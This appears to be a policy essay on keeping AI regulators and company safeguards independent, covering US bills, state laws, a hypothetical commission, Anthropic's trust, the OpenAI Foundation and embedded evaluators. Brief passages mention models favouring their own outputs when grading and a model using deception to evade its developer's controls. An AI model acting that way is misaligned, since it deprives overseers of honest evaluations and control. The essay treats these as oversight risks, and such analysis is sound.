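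The European Union's AI Office is much harder to strip of its powers. The EU's AI Act defines the office as a function of the European Commission, so every power the Act gives the office belongs to the Commission. The Commission could dissolve the office by repealing its own decision of January 2024, but the powers would remain until the European Parliament and the member governments changed the Act. Only the Commission can propose such a change. This arrangement doesn't protect the independence of the people who use the powers. The office's director is a Commission official whom the Commission can move to another post, and the Commission also wants Europe to have a successful AI industry. A panel of independent scientists partly remedies this, because it can send the office a formal alert about a dangerous model.

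California's law, SB 53, requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The governor can dismiss that office's director but cannot stop enforcement by dismissing anyone, because the attorney general, whom voters elect separately, decides whether to seek penalties. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, expects how California implements the law to matter well beyond the state. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties and takes effect on 1 January 2027.

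### The bills in Congress

Three bills would give the United States a much stronger AI regulator. All three would place it in the Commerce Department, set up a testing regime and let the government block dangerous models (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). A fourth bill, from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal in 2025, would put testing in the Energy Department. The two senators were still pressing for a vote in September 2026 (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

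| Bill | Who tests the models | What a company needs before release |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FRONTIER Act | Private verification organisations | No binding federal standard, but the government can block a dangerous model |
| MONITOR Act | Private verification organisations | Government approval |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the companies | Compliance with government standards; the commerce secretary can block release |
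| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Energy Department | Participation in the tests |

The SAFE AI Act goes furthest. It would cover models that a company uses only internally and let CAISI limit how fast a company's models gain new capabilities. According to the sponsors' announcement, the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), it would also include civil penalties and emergency powers. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), is weaker than its penalties suggest. A company that releases an advanced model without taking part in the tests would be fined at least $1 million a day, but one that takes part could release the model whatever the results.

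The FRONTIER Act grew out of a longer draft, the Great American AI Act. That draft would have established CAISI by law, with a director appointed by the commerce secretary, according to a summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. It would also have authorised $100 million a year for the center and let it pay experts more than the normal civil service scale, according to a companion document from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026). Even then, Congress would have to vote the money each year, and a later Congress could give the center $10 million without amending the act.

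Abolishing a regulator created by statute takes another statute, which would already be an improvement on a decision by one secretary. Independence also depends on who does the testing. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) objects that safety claims currently rest on companies' own tests or on assessors the companies choose. It proposes an independent body to accredit and fund the assessors. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that, with only about five frontier developers, government testing might be faster and more independent than building a private industry of assessors. That argument is persuasive on independence from companies, but government testing would make the government's own weaknesses matter more.

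### At-will dismissal inside the Commerce Department

Since *Slaughter*, the president can dismiss members of a commission that enforces the law against companies, so a regulator gives up less independence by sitting inside a department than it used to. But the department still adds a secretary who can overrule the regulator's director, and the president can dismiss them both. Suppose a government evaluator working inside a company under the SAFE AI Act finds that a new model helps people make pathogens. The director wants to stop its release, but the secretary makes the final decision. If the company persuades the president to intervene, he only has to call the secretary, and nobody outside may ever learn of the evaluator's warning.

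Congress may still be able to protect some lower-ranking officials from dismissal. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Supreme Court has twice let Congress restrict the dismissal of certain officers appointed by department heads, and that *Slaughter* did not explicitly overrule those cases. But the Court has described this exception as covering officers with limited duties and no policymaking authority. An evaluator who only runs tests and writes reports therefore has a better claim to protection than a director who can block a model worth billions of dollars.

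One way to use this distinction is to separate testing from enforcement and put the testing body under Congress. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending, already works this way. The president cannot dismiss its head, who serves a 15-year term. But the Supreme Court held in 1986 that this official may not execute the laws, because Congress can remove him. An AI testing office set up the same way could examine models and publish its findings, but it could not stop a release. If a company refused it access to models, the office might have to wait for the Justice Department, which answers to the president, to go to court.

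The Commerce Department also promotes American industry, so it may be reluctant to publicise the dangers of a leading export. The Atomic Energy Commission had a similar conflict because it both promoted and regulated nuclear reactors. In 1974 Congress broke it up and gave the regulation to a new agency. A separate AI agency would no longer be protected from the president, but its head would not have to promote the industry's sales.

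### A seven-member commission under four attacks

An imaginary AI safety commission has seven members with seven-year terms, and one term ends each year. The president fills vacancies and may dismiss members only for stated faults. Companies may not release a frontier model without the commission's approval, which takes five votes. Any three members can impose a 30-day halt on a model already in use, but a longer halt needs a court order. The commission must publish its test results. It has $100 million a year, tests 40 models at $2 million each, and spends the other $20 million on other work.

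**A hostile president** wants the commission to favour his allies. If he could dismiss members at will, he could replace five as fast as the Senate confirmed their successors. If members are protected from dismissal, he has to wait for vacancies. Even if a term ends on the day he takes office, the fifth vacancy comes four years later, on the day he leaves, so a president with a single four-year term can't control approvals. But he can appoint three members within two to three years, and three members can halt models. His appointees could use short halts to punish companies that displease him. In the United States, approving and halting models is almost certainly executive power, so *Slaughter* would let him dismiss members instead of waiting for vacancies.

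**An industry-funded legislature** could weaken the commission without removing any commissioners. The California and New York laws cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. If the commission's statute used the same threshold, the legislature could raise it to 10²⁷ and exempt many models from review. A two-thirds requirement for amending the statute could stop this, but an ordinary American law cannot impose one on later Congresses. Such a requirement also works best against a single party, and an industry can fund both parties. Leading the Future, a political fund that AI investors and executives launched in 2025 with more than $100 million, has separate arms for supporting Republicans and Democrats.

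Companies can also supply the text of a law. In October, *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) described a leaked draft that the AI developer Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it might even make it harder to stop a dangerous release than it is now. Lawmakers should still hear from companies, which have a legitimate interest in the laws that govern them and often know where a draft would fail. But it helps if someone else, preferably the regulator, can publish an equally detailed assessment of a draft.

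**A budget cut** to $10 million would pay for at most five tests a year, leaving at least 35 models untested. If the statute requires approval before release, those 35 models wait, and their developers have a strong reason to ask Congress to restore the money. If the statute treats a model as approved when the commission hasn't answered within, say, 30 days, all 35 reach the public untested. A company that wanted a weak regulator would lobby hard for the 30-day rule.

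In 1995, a new majority in Congress closed the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised members on scientific questions, by ending its funding. Congress never repealed the law that created the office. Fees from developers would protect the commission from being closed this way, but they would give the companies some influence. American drug companies have paid fees to help fund reviews of their products since 1992, and every five years the Food and Drug Administration negotiates with them over how fast it should work.

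**A captured majority** of four members would also benefit from the commission's protections. If the three honest members' terms ended first, a president who wanted to repair the commission might have to wait up to four years to fill the first captured seat. The voting rules help more, because four members cannot approve a model alone, and the three honest members can halt a dangerous model and publish their reasons. If the companies win over a fifth member, they control approvals, and the remaining two can only publish their reasons. The same rules also let three members who favour one developer halt a rival's model, so a longer halt should need a court's approval.

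| Device | Hostile president | Industry-funded legislature | Budget cut | Captured majority |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Protection from dismissal | Makes him wait for vacancies | No effect | No effect | Keeps captured members in office |
| Staggered terms | Spread his appointments over years | Little effect | No effect | Delay repair by up to four years |
| Five votes to approve | Denies him control in one term | No effect | No effect | Stops four members acting alone |
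| Three votes to halt | Gives his appointees a weapon | No effect | Still works if evidence exists | Lets the honest minority act |
| No release without approval | Makes a standstill costly for companies | Gives companies a reason to weaken the law | Turns the cut into a backlog | Makes each approval worth buying |
| Fees fixed by law | Keep money coming in | Last until the law changes | Replace the lost money | Fund the captured body too |
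| Duty to publish | Can expose pressure | Informs voters | Shows what went untested | Lets outsiders check |
| Expiry date | Lets him veto renewal | Lets one chamber demand concessions | No effect | Lets one chamber close the body |
| State regulators | Keep working | Work until Congress overrides them | Keep working | Keep working |

The approval requirement changes the incentives most. When the Federal Election Commission lost its quorum, the people it oversees benefited. If an AI commission with an approval requirement lost its quorum, companies could not release new models. They would have a strong reason to get the vacancies filled, though also a reason to insist on friendly nominees. This is an advantage of the MONITOR Act's licensing system and a good argument against adding automatic approval to it. But an inactive commission would also hold up safe and useful models, so Congress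 would face strong pressure to drop the requirement during a long standstill.

### Models change faster than commissioners

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, estimated in 2025 that the length of the software tasks models could complete was doubling about every seven months. At that rate, the length grows over m months by a factor of

2^(m/7).

It grows about sixfold in 18 months and more than a hundredfold in four years. The estimate covers one kind of task, and the pace may have changed since. But even at half that speed, a commissioner on a seven-year term would end up regulating models very different from those she was appointed to understand.

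This makes slow turnover more harmful, because a captured commission might oversee several generations of models before an honest president could appoint a majority. Dividing appointments among several institutions avoids that problem, but an American commission that enforces the law could divide them only in part, since the Constitution requires the president to appoint its members.

The technical rules need to change faster than the commission's membership. Statutes that fix a threshold such as 10²⁶ operations soon cover the wrong models, because developers learn to get more from less computing power. Every year, California's technology department must recommend updates to the definitions in the state's law, but the legislature has to adopt them. A commission could move more quickly if the statute fixed its independence and duties but let it set the thresholds. To stop a captured majority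 from exempting companies it favors, the law could require five votes to exempt a type of model but only four to include one.

A slow start can do as much damage as slow repair. Hashim and colleagues consider delay the SAFE AI Act's biggest problem, since most of its measures would begin 18 months after passage. Its emergency powers would begin almost at once, but they would help only if someone in government could already recognise an emergency. The Institute for Security and Technology similarly argues that a proposed requirement to test models before release would bind companies only as far as CAISI had the staff and tools to keep up.

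### Experts with ties to the companies

The usual remedies for industry influence depend on a regulator finding enough qualified people outside the industry. This is difficult for frontier AI, because much of the relevant knowledge comes from training very large models, which few universities can afford. In 2024, Britain's AI Safety Institute hired Geoffrey Irving, who had worked at both OpenAI and Google DeepMind, as its research director. A strict ban on industry ties would have excluded him, even if he was the right person for the job.

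Shares are easier to deal with than past employment. Many people who have worked at AI companies own shares in them, and a single approval could change what those shares are worth. A law can require commissioners to sell such shares before they take office. Shares in a company that isn't publicly traded can be hard to sell, though, so the law might need to let an independent trustee hold them, and to bar the commissioner from voting on that company until they are sold.

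Better pay would also help regulators recruit, so the Great American AI Act's exemption from the civil service pay scale is one of its most useful provisions. Public salaries won't match what the companies offer leading researchers, but a higher salary could be enough for someone who wants to work in the public interest and has a family or a mortgage to support.

### When the regulator relies on the model

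AI regulators increasingly need AI to do their work. Testing a model may produce millions of answers, and no public body can hire enough people to read them all. The best tool for grading them may be the model under review or a closely related one, whereas bank examiners do not usually rely on a bank to examine itself.

Arjun Panickssery, Samuel Bowman and Shi Feng found in 2024 that language models tended to rate their own writing above other texts that human readers considered equally good. The better a model was at recognising its own writing, the stronger this preference was. Their experiments used summaries of news articles, so the size of the effect may differ in safety tests. The risk is still plausible enough that a regulator shouldn't use a model to evaluate itself.

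Using another company's model removes that conflict, but it may create a shared weakness. If California, New York and the federal regulator all mark their tests with the same model, and it systematically misses one kind of deception, all three regulators will miss it. The supplier could also change the model without telling them or end their access during a dispute.

A regulator can reduce these risks by running a fixed copy of a model on its own computers, using models from at least two developers, and having people check a random sample of the answers. Models that anyone can download are useful because no supplier can withdraw them, but they are generally weaker than the models under test.

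### Keeping state regulators

The strongest argument for state regulators is that they owe their jobs to different people than federal regulators do. A president who silences CAISI cannot dismiss California's attorney general. In a September letter to Senate leaders, published by the advocacy group ARI (2026), many organisations therefore asked for binding federal standards that states may exceed. Jacobs and her co-sponsors want the SAFE AI Act to set such standards too.

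State laws also cover gaps in federal ones. FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares the Great American AI Act with the California and New York laws. Under the federal draft, a model's use of deception to evade its developer's controls would not by itself count as a critical safety incident, whereas the state definitions include such cases. If the draft had replaced the state laws, developers might no longer have had to report this behaviour, which makes a model hard to oversee.

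The main argument against state regulators is that conflicting rules waste effort, and that a small state office can add paperwork but no expertise. States also lack the classified information needed to judge some weapons risks. These are serious objections to letting many states approve models, but they are weaker against laws that require publication and incident reports, because a company can send much the same report to several offices. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports signs of a consensus on published safety frameworks, which should make these duties easier to combine. A sensible division would leave approval to one federal body and let every state investigate, publish and seek penalties.

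A large weakness of state regulators is that Congress can override their laws. In December 2025, President Trump also ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the Great American AI Act the best federal framework on offer, but thought its sweeping override of state laws would make it do more harm than good. In July, the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte announced the bill's successor, the FRONTIER Act, in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). Its override was narrower and applied to new state laws on outside audits, incident reports and risk disclosures for frontier models, according to Policy Gradients' *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*. The latest versions of all three main bills leave stronger state laws in place, but a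 later Congress could reverse that by an ordinary vote.

### What should expire

Gersen's argument for temporary laws on new risks fits AI well, because a rule written for today's models may soon be useless or harmful. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill would end its testing program after seven years unless Congress renewed it. The Energy Department would have to propose a permanent oversight system within 360 days of the bill's passage, and it would update that proposal every year. Congress would then have about six years to act on the proposal before the testing program expired.

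Congress has a poor record of acting on AI, so members might not agree to extend testing even with six years to do so. Testing would then stop when models are probably far more capable than today's. The EU's approach is safer. The Commission must assess by August 2028 whether the AI Office has enough powers and resources, but the office continues whatever the result. The weakness of this approach is that the Commission is reviewing part of its own organization.

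The seven-year clause ends the program but not the rule that companies must take part in it before releasing a model. Read literally, this would prevent companies from releasing any model after the program closed. A court would probably reject that reading, and the drafters are unlikely to have intended it. But the idea is useful, because if a company's permission to release models expired along with the regulator, the company would have to campaign for renewal alongside supporters of oversight.

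An expiry date can also limit an override of state laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that the Great American AI Act would have overridden state laws for only three years. If Congress then did nothing, the states would regain their powers, and companies that preferred a single federal rule would have to show that it had worked. Three years is a long time in AI, so the states would need to keep enough expert staff to resume regulating.

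## Checks created by AI companies themselves

AI companies have set up their own checks while Congress debates. Anthropic has a trust that elects directors, a foundation controls OpenAI, and both companies let outside evaluators work with their internal models. Each check rests on a charter, contract or company policy that the company it restrains helped write and may be able to change.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

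Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people the company affects and its stated purpose of responsibly developing advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. Only shareholders can sue over that balance, and Delaware law protects almost any informed decision by directors who have no conflict of interest. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* concedes that this legal form lets directors weigh the public interest but doesn't make them accountable to the public.

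The trust is supposed to fill that gap. It has five seats, one of which was empty in late October 2026, and its trustees have no financial stake in the company. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), they serve one-year terms and elect their own successors after consulting Anthropic. Self-election keeps investors from picking the trustees, but if the trustees grew too close to the company, they would keep choosing people like themselves.

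The trust holds one special share, which earns no money and carries only the right to elect certain directors. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its stock market listing in November, describes those directors as a majority of the board. The trust's control over that majority is incomplete, though, according to Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*:

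| Seats on the board | Who fills them |
| --- | --- |
| 3 | The trust alone |
| 1 | The trust, with the consent of the board's nominating committee |
| 3 | Shareholders; the seven founders together hold 50.1 percent of the votes |

Ortutay reports that the founders will probably control the nominating committee. If the committee rejects the trust's choice for the fourth seat, the company's employees decide by vote, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of a TechCrunch report. The committee can also refer any attempt by the trust to remove that director without cause to the employees. Limits on removal without cause usually protect overseers from those they check, but this one protects a director from the trust, which is the overseer.

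In a serious dispute with the founders, the trust can count on three of the seven seats and needs the employees' support for a fourth. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, similarly concludes from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Many employees care about safety, and some joined Anthropic because of it. But if the trust tried to stop a profitable release, it would need the votes of people whose savings depend on the company.

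OpenAI's employees faced a similar choice in November 2023, when the nonprofit board that controlled the company fired its chief executive, Sam Altman. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and investors pressed for his return. Although the board had the legal power to dismiss Altman, he was back within days, and most of the directors who had removed him left (Stokel-Walker, *As Anthropic Goes Public*, 2026).

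Empty seats have weakened Anthropic's trust too. On 14 April 2026 it appointed a fourth director, Vas Narasimhan, which gave its appointees a majority. In May another of its appointees, Jay Kreps, resigned. That left three trust appointees and three other directors, and under the charter then in force the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie. The trust could have filled the seat itself, but it was still empty in late October. Directors don't always side with whoever chose them, so the vacancy may not have changed any decisions, but the trust lost its majority without anyone attacking it.

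A trustee can also go to work for the company. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California judge, left the trust in August 2026 to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). Nothing suggests that he had been lenient toward the company. But keeping trustees from owning shares only partly protects their independence if they can later take a well-paid post there. A waiting period of two or three years would be an easy improvement.

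Even a united trust has no direct say over a particular model. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that the prospectus denies the trustees any authority over daily management or strategy. Under the charter that loops describes, Anthropic had to notify the trust before certain steps, such as giving a sufficiently capable model to someone else. The trustees' main remedy for a decision they oppose is to replace directors, which is slow when a release is a week away.

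### Who can change the trust

The trust's original design let a large enough majority of shareholders amend the trust without the trustees' consent. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) calls this a failsafe against the trustees and says the required majority was to grow as the technology became more powerful. Longterm Wiki's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* puts the required majority at 85 percent of the voting power from November 2025.

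The listing changed how such a threshold would work. If the founders' 50.1 percent counts towards the 85 percent, they would need another 34.9 points, or about 70 percent of everyone else's votes, to amend the trust. Outside shareholders could never amend it without the founders. The threshold would therefore give the trust fairly strong protection against impatient investors, but less protection if founders and investors agreed that the trust had become a nuisance.

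*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objected early on that shareholders might be able to overrule the trustees and that outsiders couldn't see on what terms. The first objection is weaker than it looks, because without this override nobody could repair a captured trust. The second was sound for years. As late as 22 October 2026, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, described the trust's rules as undisclosed. Four days later Anthropic filed the trust agreement with its prospectus, according to the list of exhibits in Rijo's *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (2026).

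Anthropic's founders lose their special share once fewer than three of the seven have remained in their joint company for 90 days, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. The trust's share has no expiry date. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic once the founders' share lapses, though he thinks it looks more like a body for good corporate governance than for AI safety. The four current trustees come from global health, national security policy, central banking and physics. They may be excellent judges of character and institutions, but they will depend on others to tell them whether a model is dangerous.

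### The OpenAI Foundation

A public official can enforce OpenAI's check, but not Anthropic's. In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation. The nonprofit that had controlled it became the OpenAI Foundation, which received about 26 percent of the shares and the sole right to appoint the company's directors. It can also remove them. State attorneys general supervise charities, so the plan could go ahead only if those of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it is based, did not object.

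Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, agreed not to object on several conditions:

- On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only its mission and must disregard shareholders' financial interests.
- The Foundation's safety and security committee can halt the release of a model, even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it.
- The committee's chair sits on the Foundation's board but not on the company's, and may observe the company's board meetings.
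- Within a year, at least two of the Foundation's directors must have no seat on the company's board.
- OpenAI must notify the attorney general before it makes significant changes to its governance.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, reached a separate agreement that also put safety first and committed OpenAI to staying in the state.

The first condition goes further than Anthropic's charter, under which directors should balance the mission against profit. The committee's power is also more practical than the right to replace directors, because the committee can stop one model without a dispute over who runs the company.

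The weak point is the overlap between the two boards. When the new structure began, every director of the Foundation except Zico Kolter, the computer scientist who chairs the safety committee, also sat on the company's board. A second independent director would help, but the others would still be judging their own decisions. The Foundation's board also decides who serves on the safety committee.

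The attorneys general could correct this, and OpenAI cannot dismiss them. But their right to advance notice is weaker than a right to refuse, and their offices have few people who understand AI and thousands of other charities to supervise. Both offices were on the ballot in November 2026, so the next holders may care less about OpenAI than the people who negotiated the terms did.

### Evaluators inside the companies

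Trustees and attorneys general usually cannot tell what a model is capable of, so they need someone who can test it. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning. Outsiders who test only released products would not have seen those models or their unedited reasoning.

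METR also reviewed part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, which assessed whether Claude could cause a catastrophe by automating AI research. According to the *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR saw five passages that Anthropic had cut from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR (2026) published both its original review and an updated one that covered changes Anthropic planned to make, so readers could compare METR's view before and after the company responded.

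On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's, and compared them to the examiners who work permanently inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. In mid-November, OpenAI announced agreements with the evaluators METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

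Comparing Anthropic's evaluators to bank examiners is a little generous, because bank examiners have a legal right of access and a bank cannot send them away. Anthropic's evaluators are there by agreement, whereas the SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside companies by law. Cultural capture is a risk under either arrangement.

The right to ask for a delay may also matter more than it seems, because a critical report published a month after a model's release cannot affect the decision to release it, though it may affect the next such decision.

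### What a redaction right can do

Anthropic used its redaction right on METR's first big report under the new arrangement. On 5 November 2026 METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought most of the increase probably came from AI helping with the research. Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative, because the evidence could help other developers speed up too.

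Details of how a company gets its models to do research would be valuable to its rivals, and people who worry about the pace of AI should not want them published. This is a serious reason to remove them, but it applies to nearly all good evidence on how AI speeds up research. The more a document reveals about this, the stronger the case for removing it.

Despite the redactions, METR published its estimate, told readers how much was missing, and said that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration. Five days later, Anthropic said it had met its safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress, though it attributed this to its expectations of future models rather than to what it had observed. METR's assessment may have influenced the announcement, but Anthropic's explanation doesn't confirm this.

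The redactions cost outsiders the ability to check METR. A captured evaluator can publish the same conclusion as a careful one, with the same pages blacked out. METR has a good record, and it helps that it states whether redactions affected its conclusions. In its report on the four companies, METR said they hadn't, apart from noted exceptions. But readers have to take such statements on trust, as they would with a less scrupulous evaluator.

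Securities law has stronger checks on redactions than AI evaluations do. Rijo describes how Anthropic blacked out prices and revenue targets in the contracts it filed with its prospectus. The rules let a company omit such details only if they are immaterial and the company treats them as private or confidential. The company must mark every omission, and the Securities and Exchange Commission can demand the full text. No comparable body reviews redactions in AI evaluations. A second evaluator or a state official with access to the unredacted report could judge whether each redaction was necessary without revealing anything to competitors.

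### Commitments a company can withdraw

In its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic committed to pause training or deployment if its models became more capable than its safeguards could handle. It dropped this unilateral commitment in February 2026. In the new version, Anthropic separates what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It promises regular risk reports and says it will delay development if it believes both that it leads the field and that the risk of catastrophe is significant.

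Anthropic mainly argued that if a careful developer stops while others carry on, the least careful ones set the pace, and the careful developer can no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, told TIME that stopping alone wouldn't help anyone. The company had also hoped that its policy would encourage others to adopt similar rules and governments to make them binding, but this had happened more slowly than it wanted.

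Chris Painter of METR told the magazine he worried that, without a fixed trigger, danger could rise gradually without setting off an alarm. Harsher criticism came in November 2026, in a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety and signed by more than 1,000 people. It said that Anthropic was "not a safe AI company" and was racing to build the self-improving AI it warned about. The organisers cited the February decision as evidence.

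Kaplan's argument may be right about a company that is behind or level with its rivals. But competition was already fierce in 2023, and a promise to pause is useful mainly when pausing would hurt the company. Anthropic could have made its promise conditional on what its rivals did from the start, which would have reassured the public less but been easier to keep.

When the commitment ended, the company's policy let the board approve changes after consulting the trust. The board did not need the trust's agreement, and the trust's appointees were not yet a majority of the directors. California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, but lets them change those frameworks if they publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. The law therefore made the change visible but did not slow it.

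A company without a binding promise can still choose restraint, but it also chooses when that restraint ends. Mowshowitz read the October prospectus as showing that, apart from embedded evaluators, Anthropic would pace its work only if the whole industry did. On 30 November Amodei nevertheless announced that the company had chosen to delay training its next model by at least six weeks. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that this would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days.

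### Making these checks harder to undo

Companies have one advantage over legislatures here. Elster's objection to self-binding was that a society has almost nothing outside itself to hold it to its promises. A company does, because courts will enforce its contracts and the state can enforce its charter. Companies could use this in several ways:

| Method | What it prevents | What it leaves open |
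| --- | --- | --- |
| An outside party must consent to changes | Quiet withdrawal by the board alone | Capture of the outside party |
| A legal duty backs the commitment | Breaking a promise while it stands | Vague promises, or lawful changes to them |
| Reports become public by default | Burying a finding | Denying access in the first place |
| Several evaluators have separate funding | Pressure on a single evaluator | A shared dependence on the company for access |

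**Consent** would have made the most difference in February. If the trust had held a veto over changes to the pause commitment, Anthropic would have had to persuade trustees with no shares in the company. The trustees might well have agreed, but they would have had to take responsibility for the change. A veto can also lock in a mistake, and in a field that changes this quickly some commitments will be mistakes. A deadline would reduce that risk. For example, the trust could delay a change for six months, after which the board could adopt it if it published an answer to the trust's objections.

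Legal duties are harder for a company to escape, but they can discourage good promises. If the law punishes a developer for breaking its own safety policy, its lawyers will prefer a policy that commits it to little. SB 53 has this problem, and a minimum standard written into law would avoid it. Anthropic's listing adds another duty, since investors can now bring claims against the company if it misleads them. Delaware also lets anyone with $2 million of a listed company's shares sue over the balance between profit and public benefit, and these investors may sue for more profit as easily as for more safety. Before the listing, an investor needed 2 percent of Anthropic to bring such a suit.

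If reports were published by default, the company would have to justify withholding information. An agreement could set a release date for every report and let the company remove a passage only if an outside referee accepts its reason. Redactions could expire after a year or two, when the information is less useful to rivals. Publication by default could also apply to the trustees. Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) ends with commentary from the trust, but the company defines what counts as success and publishes the report. A separate report by the trustees would be more informative, particularly when they disagree with the board.

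Having several evaluators helps only if their work overlaps, so that one can report a problem that another misses or plays down. OpenAI's four evaluators each have an agreed scope, so only one may be examining any given question. Evaluators should also work at the same time, because the study of American bank supervisors found that taking turns let a lenient supervisor undo a strict one's work.

Separate funding is hard to arrange because so much of the money and expertise in this field is connected to the companies. Goodfire has had Anthropic as an investor since 2025 and now evaluates OpenAI, Anthropic's main competitor. That could make Goodfire tougher on OpenAI, or just make its criticism less credible. A common fund that developers must pay into, with someone else assigning the evaluators, would reduce such ties, but only a legal right of access could stop a company from shutting out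 all evaluators at once.
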